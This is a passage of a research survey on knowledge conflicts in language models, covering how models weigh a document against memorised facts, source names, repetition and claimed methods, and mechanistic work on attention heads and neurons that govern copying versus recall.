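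Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage raised context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and a maximum of 57. Whether coherence should have this effect is harder to decide. If carefully written pages are more accurate than careless ones, there is some reason to trust a fluent, detailed passage. But a false passage can be just as fluent as a true one, and anyone can now generate false passages with a language model.

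### What the task asks for

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how strongly models keep to memory when a document contradicts it because they studied different situations. On this account, the document's coherence matters most when the model is given only a document. When the model has also stated its own answer, how well it learned the fact matters most. An instruction about which source to use outweighs both. The claim about coherence rests on a comparison of earlier work by others, but Jeripity Venkata tested the claim about instructions directly.

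The test put false sentences before 100 questions and changed only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer practically every time. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. Gemini had almost always abandoned its earlier answers when a user cited a new source, so this was a default behaviour that an instruction could change.

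Sun and colleagues found that full passages are harder to ignore. They told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and counted an answer as correct if it matched what the model had said without a passage. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, 33.7% when it contradicted that memory plausibly, and 71.8% when it did so implausibly, for example by claiming that an alien dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. GPT-5.2's answers therefore depended partly on plausibility, which is relevant to whether a passage is right.

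Sun and colleagues took the plausible passages from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched to the passage's answer disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily say anything false. This makes the 33.7% figure less alarming. Jeripity Venkata's prompts were also easier to resist because they contained a single sentence with a randomly chosen name and warned of possible errors.

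Models can also rely on memory when the task does not call for it. This affects research on knowledge conflicts because researchers often have a language model grade answers against a reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades agreed less with human grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than human graders agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, an answer faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Such a grader can make a method that increases reliance on context look less effective than it is.

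### Named sources and repeated text

When two documents disagree about a subject that the model has never met, the model may have little to judge by except where the documents come from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this situation with 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented newspaper, government agency, social media user or private person, and measured how much the model's answer changed:

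source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here A is the value in the table from the source of interest. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders to balance out any tendency to choose the first.

All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option, even for tables without sources, where nothing could settle the question.

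The ranking is a reasonable default, since a registry office is probably a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. But both values were invented and equally plausible, so the experiment measures which sources models favour and cannot show whether this leads them to correct answers.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's table, with an average shift of 30 points. Showing the same table under the names of two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single table had both users' names in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government agency's table. The models responded strongly to the number of copies and only weakly to the number of sources, even though a second independent source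 adds evidence and a repeated copy does not.

Repetition has the same effect in conflicts with memory. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, a second copy of the false sentence made every Pythia model favour the false capital in at least 85% of prompts. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, and expected them to report both answers. In 23% of the errors, the model gave only the contradicting answer. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage did not change this share, but repeating the passage to match the length of the explained version raised it to 48%.

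The way a search system divides text into results can change how much weight a model gives that text. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words, in the same order, either as one result or as several. They tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters and measured how each divided its probability between two opposing answers. Splitting one document into several results raised the share of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging four separate documents into one result lowered the share of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. A system that cuts long pages into several results may therefore unintentionally give those pages extra weight.

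Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. They had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to imitate the unchanged original, the teacher. On a prompt with a repeated table, the student had to produce the probabilities that the teacher gave without the repetition:

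loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, plain ‖ student, plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher, plain ‖ student, repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second trains it to ignore repetition. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

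The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for a government agency's table over an unsourced one fell much less, from 29.6 points to 21.5. This is more selective than a uniform shift, because it removes most of the response to repetition, which is irrelevant, and keeps most of the response to the source, which may be relevant. However, the training also brought the effect of two users with separate tables closer to that of two users who share one, so the model may give too little weight to real agreement between sources.

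### Impressive methods and good track records

A source can also gain influence by describing its methods. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such descriptions. In a simulated workplace chat, four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and an analyst disagreed with the other three. The analyst either gave a bare number or added a description of methods and statistics. Some of the statistics were impossible. One version gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, a precision that would require a sample in the millions. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst as

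(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

This is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst.

A suitable description of methods considerably increased the models' reliance on the analyst, while technical jargon from an unrelated field hardly did. The six models were much worse at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, which added about 74% as much influence. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review the impossible interval on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models that show their written reasoning questioned the interval in it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and the models often relied on the analyst anyway. The description mattered most when the analyst stood alone, which is also when a false claim most needs checking.

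Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism, but a checklist naming the exact statistical checks to make helped two of their models separate valid from impossible statistics, even as it made them more sceptical overall. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. GPT-5.4's reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. However, the checklist raised Qwen 32B's reliance in both cases, and writing it required knowing the flaws in advance.

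A source's past accuracy is better evidence than its name or style. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models disputes between two sources. One source had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports, and the other in 4 of 8. If exactly one is right this time and their errors are unrelated, the odds in favour of the better source are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. Other things being equal, a model should therefore always side with the better source, and change its answer whenever the two records are swapped.

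The table shows how often some of the models identified the source with the better record when asked directly. The other columns show how far three changes to the prompt moved the models' choices, in percentage points. The order of the text is not evidence, so ideally changing it would have no effect.

| Model | Identified the better record | Exchanging the records | Changing when events happened | Changing the order of the text |
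|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All seven models could tell which source had the better record, but only some used this when choosing an answer. GPT-6 Sol used it perfectly, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice in response. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored the records, but its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or a single one. The same distinction shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, but by 42 points when Zhang and colleagues arranged the reports differently.

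A prompt can lead some models to use evidence they would otherwise neglect. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts before the question, the effect of swapping the records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. Organising the same facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The rule contained no new information about either source, so the model had been failing to use evidence already in its prompt. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point under every prompt, even though the model could identify the better record 87% of the time.

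## Attention heads that copy and attention heads that recall

Attention heads carry both "London" and "Warsaw" to the end of the prompt, so they are a natural place to intervene. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups identified heads that favour one of the two answers, then scaled or removed a few of them to change which answer the model gave. Nearly all their prompts contained a false statement, so they rarely tested how these changes affect the model's answers when the context is true.

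### How far one head favours an answer

Head attribution divides the logit difference between the two answers among individual heads. Let o be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and let u(t) be the unembedding vector for token t. The head's direct contribution is

d = o · u(London) − o · u(Warsaw)

The value of d is positive for a context head and negative for a memory head. Yu and colleagues calculated d for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from context and half from memory. The values varied between prompts, but for some heads d kept the same sign throughout. They picked the memory head and the context head from this group that changed the most answers when scaled, and tuned the scaling factor α for each.

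If we ignore normalization and effects on later layers, multiplying a head's output by α changes the logit difference by (α − 1) × d, where d is the head's original contribution to that difference. The chosen memory head was 15.7, in layer 15, and the factor that best suppressed memory was −0.7. On a prompt where this head's d is −2, the factor changes its contribution to +1.4, which shifts the logit difference by 3.4 in favour of "London".

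On the full set of 62,992 prompts, scaling head 15.7 by −0.7 raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Promoting memory was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised memory answers only to 50%, and reversing the strongest context head added about 6 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough to restore facts stored in MLP layers. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found a similar asymmetry in three newer small models, using steering vectors instead of scaling heads.

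Some of the gain in context answers may come from a change in wording. Before the intervention, 7,961 of the model's answers began by restating "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of the answers that began this way named the false capital. Restating the sentence repeats the words that came just before "London" in the prompt, which is when an induction head copies. The head may therefore affect how the model phrases its answer as well as how strongly it recalls the capital.

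To see what head 15.7 writes, Yu and colleagues decomposed the matrix that converts what a head attends to into what it adds to the residual stream. This yields a list of directions ordered by strength, each corresponding to a set of tokens. Many of the sets were geographical, such as "Italian", "Naples" and "pasta", or "Japan", "Singapore" and "Tokyo". The researchers concluded that the head handles geography rather than truthfulness in general. A second memory head, 11.11, had a similar effect on the answers, but what it wrote was harder to interpret.

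The head's effect did not generalize to other subjects. Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about subjects such as products, people and places. The model gave fewer context answers and fewer memory answers, and more answers that matched neither.

Scaling head 15.7 also removed the effect of frequency, so the model almost never gave the memory answer, however common the country was in training text. Yu and colleagues present this as a sign of success, which it is if the aim is control. But the scaled model no longer responds to evidence about its own memory, which makes the method close to clamping. Amplifying the context head had a weaker effect. It raised context answers by about 12 points and left the influence of frequency in place.

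### Tracing the conflict and pruning heads

Jin and colleagues first looked for where in the network the two answers interact. They set the outputs of MLP or attention layers to zero, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how the probability of GPT-2 XL's original answer changed. Among MLP layers, the early ones had a large effect and the late ones almost none. Attention had the most effect in the middle and upper layers at the last token. They then blocked attention from the last token to individual words and found that the last token takes in the relation ("capital") first, then the country in the question, and finally the false capital or the country named in the context.

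Jin and colleagues divide the process of answering into three stages: enriching the words of the prompt, passing the question to the last token, and extracting the competing answers. The conflict arises in the final stage, so their method, PH3 (Pruning Head via Path Patching), intervenes on the memory heads and context heads.

Path patching is a form of activation patching that isolates one head. To score a head's support for the context answer, the researchers

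1. run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output;
2. run it on a corrupted prompt, in which an "unknown" token replaces the false capital, and record the outputs again;
3. rerun the original prompt with the target head's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its original output.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents them from reacting to the change, so the effect on the answer comes from the target head. The score is the amount by which the patch reduces the advantage of the context answer:

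score = [P(London) − P(Warsaw)] original − [P(London) − P(Warsaw)] patched

A head with a strongly negative score makes the context answer less likely. To increase reliance on context, PH3 sets the outputs of the most negative heads to zero. To increase reliance on memory, it uses a corresponding score for the memory answer and removes the heads that make that answer less likely. In both cases it only removes heads and does not amplify any. When Li and colleagues later used PH3 as a baseline, they tuned the number of pruned heads between 1 and 15.

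Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the share of memory answers to questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. In its other mode, it raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The table gives results for three of the models. The researchers scored the heads only on capitals, so the rows for the Country dataset show whether the effect transfers.

| Model | Dataset | Memory answers, before and after | Context answers, before and after |
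|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Capitals | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | Capitals | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Capitals | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Country | 37.2% → 50.9% | 62.8% → 75.7% |
| GPT-J | Country | 54.0% → 58.9% | 46.0% → 86.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Country | 52.9% → 76.9% | 46.8% → 94.7% |

For capitals, removing several heads almost completely restored the models' use of memory, whereas amplifying a single memory head in Pythia-1.4b had not. Intervening on attention heads can therefore bring back a memorized fact, at least in these models. On the Country dataset, however, it was again harder to get GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B to use memory than to use context.

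Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads, because the heads they identified on capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents. But all of these are geographical, and Yu and colleagues' intervention failed when the questions went beyond geography. A test on 1,000 general questions that people had typed into a search engine gives better evidence that the heads work broadly. Each question came with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant, and pruning improved the models' recall of the correct answer by 6.2% on average. Jin and colleagues did not test how pruning affects the models' other abilities, and they warn that the removed heads may have other functions.

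### Promoting a fact or suppressing a copy

Ortu and colleagues studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the repeated-sentence prompts described earlier, such as the one that credits Google with the iPhone. The model nearly always gave the false word. Using head attribution, they found that several heads promoted the false word, while two, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, strongly promoted the true one. These two heads accounted for about 70% of all contributions to the true word in the network. Knocking out both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.1% to 0.65%.

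The two heads that favoured "Apple" as the iPhone's developer attended mainly to "Google", the false word, rather than to "iPhone", where one would expect them to extract the fact. They each lowered the logit of "Google" by more than a point, further than any of the remaining heads did. They also gave "Apple" a lower logit than the average for their layers, so "Apple" gained on "Google" only because "Google" lost more.

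Ortu and colleagues therefore multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false word by 5 in each of the two heads, leaving the heads' other attention weights unchanged. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already explained what L10H7 does in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head lowers most, and for 95.7%, the head attends most strongly to the token that the model is predicting. When the researchers deleted everything in the head except this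 behaviour, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

Copy suppression makes a model more accurate on its training text, because earlier layers often predict repeated words too strongly. It also complicates experiments on heads, because when a researcher removes a head that copies, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, and the output changes less than the copying head's importance would imply. In one task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this "self-repair" to L10H7 and L11H10. This is a reason to doubt any method that judges a head by removing only that head. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) similarly criticizes PH3 for examining each head in isolation and ignoring interactions between heads.

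Yu and colleagues describe heads that promote the memorized answer, while Ortu and colleagues find that factual answers come mostly from suppressing the alternative. Head attribution alone cannot distinguish promotion from suppression, because d is only the difference between a head's effects on the two answers. A head that raises "Warsaw" by 2 and a head that lowers "London" by 2 both have a d of −2. The geographical word lists for head 15.7 cannot distinguish them either, because the decomposition does not determine the sign of each direction. A head that suppresses "Tokyo" could yield the same list as one that promotes it.

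Jin and colleagues have more direct evidence that memory heads promote the memory answer. When they decoded the outputs of these heads in GPT-2 XL, the top token was the memory answer far more often than the context answer. A head that only suppressed the copied word would not be expected to produce this pattern. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Yu and colleagues' because they used more varied subjects, framed the prompts differently and changed single attention weights instead of whole heads. A prompt that repeats a sentence word for word also makes copying more likely, so there is more copying to suppress. Promotion and suppression probably both occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt.

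A head that promotes "Warsaw" at least carries information about what the model has learned. But when a head suppresses whichever word the model is about to copy, that isn't evidence that the model has judged the prompt false, because the head would do the same if the prompt were true.

### Boosting the same heads when the prompt is true

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this prediction. They first reproduced the main result of Ortu and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, factual answers peaked at 52.7% when the heads were boosted by a factor of 10, slightly above the 50.3% at a factor of 5. Boosting random heads in the same layers had no comparable effect. They then replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so the model only had to repeat a correct statement, and boosted the same heads.

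Accuracy fell steadily as the factor rose. GPT-2 small's accuracy was below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The dataset contained only facts that the model could complete correctly without a preceding statement. Boosting these heads therefore made a model fail even when its memory and its context were both right, which a simple shift from context to memory would not do.

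At moderate factors, the damage was smaller than the gain on false prompts, but this was not because the penalty was selective. Suppose that after a false statement "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" 13. Subtracting 4 from the stated word, "Google", leaves it at 11, so "Apple" becomes the top answer. After a true statement, copying and memory both support "Apple", which might have a logit of 18 against 12 for the next candidate. Subtracting the same 4 leaves "Apple" at 14, which is still the highest logit only because memory supported it too.

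If the model's memory is out of date, that protection disappears. A true sentence saying that Spain won the World Cup would be penalized as "Google" was, and the model would go back to answering "Argentina". Campregher and colleagues did not test true statements that correct the model, which would be the more informative half of a two-sided test.

They also found that many of the restored facts may have been copied from elsewhere in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Apple A5" does when the question is who developed it. When the heads suppressed "Google", the model could often copy "Apple" without recalling anything. At a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others, where it answered with neither word 45% of the time. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Without them, boosting the heads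 raised its factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

The wording of the false statement also mattered. When it read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the final sentence kept its usual form, the unmodified GPT-2 small gave the true answer 22% of the time instead of 4%. Boosting the heads by a factor of 5 raised this to 77%. The intervention had a larger effect because the two sentences no longer matched, which weakened copying. Replacing the opening word "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" did not change which answer the main heads favoured.

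### Heads that specialise in a kind of answer

Campregher and colleagues also looked for the specialisation that Yu and colleagues had reported. They sorted the prompts by the kind of subject and the kind of answer, such as a location, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2 small, the kind of answer changed how strongly the main heads contributed, but each head still favoured the same source, either context or memory. The kind of subject mattered much less.

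Heads were more specialised in Pythia-6.9B, where several had a large influence on some kinds of answer and almost none on others. Head L24H5 supported the false word when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a researcher looking only at averages would have dismissed it. This is consistent with the failure of head 15.7 on CounterFact, and a set of heads chosen on one subject may therefore push answers on another subject in the wrong direction. The comparison involves only two models from different families, and Campregher and colleagues say that testing the effect of size would require several models from one family.

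Later work suggests that heads specialise only partly. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied prompts in which a true sentence about one subject misleads the model about another, as when a statement of France's capital precedes a question about Germany's. The sets of heads found for different relations shared a component that reduced these errors across relations, and each set had a part specific to its relation. A method could therefore use the shared heads across relations and add others for a particular relation. Heads can also change role with the kind of conflict, even when the topic stays the same.

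### Neurons that restrain confidence in a copy

Some MLP neurons also restrain copying. A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer, with its own activation and output vector. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined "entropy neurons", a small group in the last MLP layer. Their output vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Adding these outputs lengthens the residual vector without favouring any token, so when the model normalizes the vector before the unembedding, all the logits shrink together. The probabilities become more even, which raises their entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

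In GPT-2 small, these neurons became more active when a sequence of tokens appeared for the second time and induction made the next token easy to predict. Holding them at their average activation from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so they seem to counteract overconfidence when the model copies.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect the choice between context and memory. They gave five models with up to 8 billion parameters repeated-sentence prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In each model, they selected the entropy neurons, at most 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer, and replaced their activations with average values.

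They conclude that the neurons play a significant role in suppressing context copying. The effect is statistically detectable but very small. It exceeded the effect of at least 91% of random sets of neurons in every model, but the source of the answer changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. In four of the models, 2.0% to 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source became context answers. In the fifth, Mistral-7B, none did. At most 2.2% of the answers that had come from memory switched to context, and in Llama-3-8B such switches were less common than with random neurons.

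This mechanism should produce a small effect. If every logit is multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1, the reliance r defined earlier (the logit difference between the two answers) becomes s × r. It moves toward zero but keeps its sign. The model's output therefore becomes less certain, but the answer from the same source remains more likely. Real entropy neurons do not scale the logits exactly evenly, which can change which answer is more likely when the two are close. Their main effect would be on how often the model samples the less likely answer, but Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their experiment could not measure that.

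### The same push on right and wrong contexts

Scaling a head by a factor α changes its contribution d by (α − 1) × d. Because α is fixed in advance, this change differs between right and wrong contexts only if d already differs between them. Head 15.7 adds geographic information, and L10H7 responds to how strongly the model is about to repeat a word, but neither property depends on whether the statement in the prompt is true. In principle, amplifying a memory head could make a model more sensitive to how well it knows a fact, if the head contributes more for familiar facts. In Pythia-1.4b, however, the intervention that worked did the reverse and removed that sensitivity.

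PH3 comes closest to a two-sided result, although its evidence comes from separate datasets. Pruning for context use helped the models when a relevant passage was available, but it also made LLaMA2-7B accept false capitals 97% of the time instead of 54%. In signal detection terms, the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) both rise. Pruning for memory use makes the model reject most false capitals, but nothing in the procedure would prevent it from rejecting true corrections too. An operator who knows whether the documents are good or bad can choose the appropriate mode, but the pruned model cannot switch modes from one document to the next.

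*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared both modes of PH3 with other methods for controlling the use of context, testing eleven models in all. The tests used passages that supported the right answer, passages that contradicted the model's memory and irrelevant passages. The methods generally struggled to do well on all three, and many looked better on simple artificial prompts than on realistic ones. When a passage contradicts the model's memory, the benchmark counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage, even if the passage is false. The benchmark can therefore detect when a method makes a model follow irrelevant text, but not when it makes a model follow false text.

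An intervention on attention heads can take into account whether the context is relevant. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how an irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" lowers the probability of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. They first replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle layers with the outputs those heads produce without the sentence. This recovered 41% to 90% of the logit that the right answer had lost, but it also made the model use helpful context less, removing 45% to 87% of the benefit from a helpful sentence.

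Kukreja and colleagues got better results by choosing heads more narrowly. They scored each head by its attention to the irrelevant text, multiplied by the fall in its direct support for the right answer. They then excluded heads that retrieve useful evidence, and stopped about ten of the remaining high-scoring heads from attending to the context when the model produced its answer. Across four tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. The two kinds of heads can be separated because few heads retrieve evidence. The *HeadMem* system (2026) finds evidence in long documents using only 16 such heads per model.

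Unlike scaling head 15.7, this is selective, but it selects by relevance rather than truth. The false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" is as relevant to the question as the correct one. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, the false sentence lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6, while the correct one raised it by 4.8. Both sentences supply an answer for the model to copy, so the false one probably reaches the output through the same retrieval heads that the method is designed to leave alone.

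## Heads that change role with the kind of conflict

Searches for context and memory heads in 2023 and 2024 mostly used substitution conflicts, in which a single false sentence gives, for example, London as the capital of Poland. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues also used coherent conflicts, in which a whole passage replaces the sentence, and found that some influential memory heads then act as context heads. They call this a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that one head contributes to both answers and its input determines which contribution is stronger.

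### Reversed and cancelled effects in Gemma-2b

Most of the evidence comes from testing Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, on capitals that it names correctly without context. Li and colleagues wrote each question in three versions: a clean prompt with no context, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict. They set the output of one layer at a time to zero. Zeroing almost any layer made the memory answer less likely in clean prompts and more likely in coherent conflicts, but had mixed effects in substitution conflicts.

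The memory answer's starting probability explains part of this pattern. In a clean prompt the answer is already likely, so damage to the model can do little except lower its probability. In a coherent conflict the probability starts at about 0.03, which leaves almost no room to fall.

Individual heads provide better evidence. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in substitution conflicts. By that test they are memory heads, although a preprint of the paper labelled them context heads. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's probability after removing the head. Head 8.0 is head 0 in layer 8.

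| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memory answer, substitution | Memory answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15.6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

Heads 9.3 and 13.5 reverse their roles in coherent conflicts, where removing either one makes the false capital less likely and the true one more likely. General damage to the model would also make a leading answer less likely, but it would tend to spread the lost probability over many tokens. Here the true capital gained about half as much probability as the false one lost, so these heads seem to support the context answer over the memory answer when the model reads a passage.

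The evidence that head 8.0 is a "memory head" is weaker. Removing it raised the context answer by 18 points but lowered the memory answer by only 3, so most of the gain came at the expense of other tokens. Head 9.3 shows the clearest reversal, since removing it substantially changed both answers in each kind of conflict.

Removing more heads can also weaken the effect. Li and colleagues used a small sample of coherent conflicts to rank heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memory answer. On the remaining prompts, that probability was 0.03 with no intervention, 0.12 after they removed the top head, 0.24 after the top three and 0.14 after the top ten. Removing the last seven heads undid nearly half of the gain, even though each was chosen because removing it alone helped. This is a problem for PH3, which scores heads one at a time and then prunes several together.

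### Why the input matters

A passage about London leaves different information in the residual stream than a single sentence does, so the same head can attend to different words and write something different. Removing an early head also changes the input of every later head, so a later head that copied "London" when the researcher scored it may do something else after the removal. The self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small is a related effect.

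Li and colleagues show how training could produce such a head in a toy two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model learns two tasks. In factual recall, the input contains a subject token among irrelevant tokens and ends with a query token, and the model must predict the subject's answer. In induction, the query token also appears earlier in the input, and the model must predict the token that followed it there.

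One second-layer head can both copy an answer from the context and recall one from memory. The first layer copies information about each token to the next position, which marks the token that followed the earlier query. The second-layer head attends from the final query token to this marked token with score a(copy) and to any subject with score a(recall). Its output matrix maps the marked token to itself with strength w(copy) and the subject to its answer with strength w(recall).

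A knowledge conflict arises when a sequence contains both a subject and an earlier query token. Reliance on the context, the logit difference r defined earlier, is then approximately

r = [w(copy) × exp(a(copy)) − w(recall) × exp(a(recall))] / Z

where Z is the total that makes the attention weights sum to one. The model copies if the first product is larger and recalls if the second is. With equal output strengths, the answer depends only on which token gets more attention.

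Two steps of gradient descent can produce this head under simplifying assumptions, including a first layer that already works perfectly. Attention starts out spread evenly, so in the first step the output matrix learns which tokens reliably occur with which answers. The second step directs attention to the positions whose content already favours the right answer. Training on two ordinary tasks therefore creates the conflict, even though the two sources never disagree in the training examples.

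The toy model has only one head in its second layer, so the tasks have to share it. The proof shows that sharing can arise, but a model with hundreds of heads could use different heads for different tasks, and only measurements like those on Gemma-2b show whether it does. No term in the formula depends on whether the copied token is true. Li and colleagues note that in a real model the strengths should vary between examples, for instance because memory is stronger for common facts.

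A component can also change role when its output stays the same. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) examined small models that read two facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and had to report the colour of one person. For a small edit to the residual stream,

change in logit difference ≈ δ · g

where δ is the vector added and g measures how strongly the later layers respond to a change in each direction. Because g depends on the prompt, the effect of a fixed δ can reverse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shu added the same vector at the same strength to two kinds of prompt with different answer words. It helped the model select the right person's colour in one and hindered it in the other.

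Shu also found that later paths worked against each other in Llama-3.2-1B. The vector's effect through attention alone reduced correct selection, while paths through both attention and MLP layers partly offset the loss. Both facts were in the prompt, so this was not a conflict with memory, but the result applies to any method that assumes a head's output always pushes toward the same answer. Li and colleagues attribute role changes to a head's input, and Shu's experiment shows that they can also come from how later layers use its output.

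### Evidence for separate routes

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) finds a cleaner division. The researchers traced information about particular entities through the layers with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect whether an activation contains given information. Ordinary probes detect a fixed set of attributes, so they added special tokens that mark which entity to look for, along with a small trainable update to the model.

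They found that separate sets of attention heads carry knowledge from context and from memory between tokens, and that heads compete for attention only within each set. When the sources conflict, traces of both answers persist across layers. When several sources agree, support for their shared answer gradually builds up, and the amount of support determines how much that answer influences the output. On this account, the model reconciles its sources by adding up support for each answer, without needing a step that rejects the false one.

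*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise separates in-context heads from parametric heads, using a method that attributes an answer to individual heads. The researchers could induce specific functions with either kind by compressing the heads into vectors or modifying their weights. Such targeted control suggests that the two kinds of head really do differ in function.

These findings may be compatible with role changes. A probe detects what a head carries, while ablation measures how removing the head changes the answer. A head could carry only context information and still affect the memory answer, because later heads respond to its output. Heads could also divide cleanly within each prompt but differently across prompts. Head 9.3's reversal shows only that its effect in substitution conflicts does not reliably predict its effect in coherent ones. Fouilhé and colleagues similarly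 conclude that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model toward either source.

### JuICE: running the model twice

To control the model despite these role changes, Li and colleagues developed JuICE, short for Just Run Twice. It requires no training, and the user first decides whether to promote the memory answer or the context answer. To promote memory, the procedure is as follows:

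1. Take four example questions, each written as a clean prompt, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
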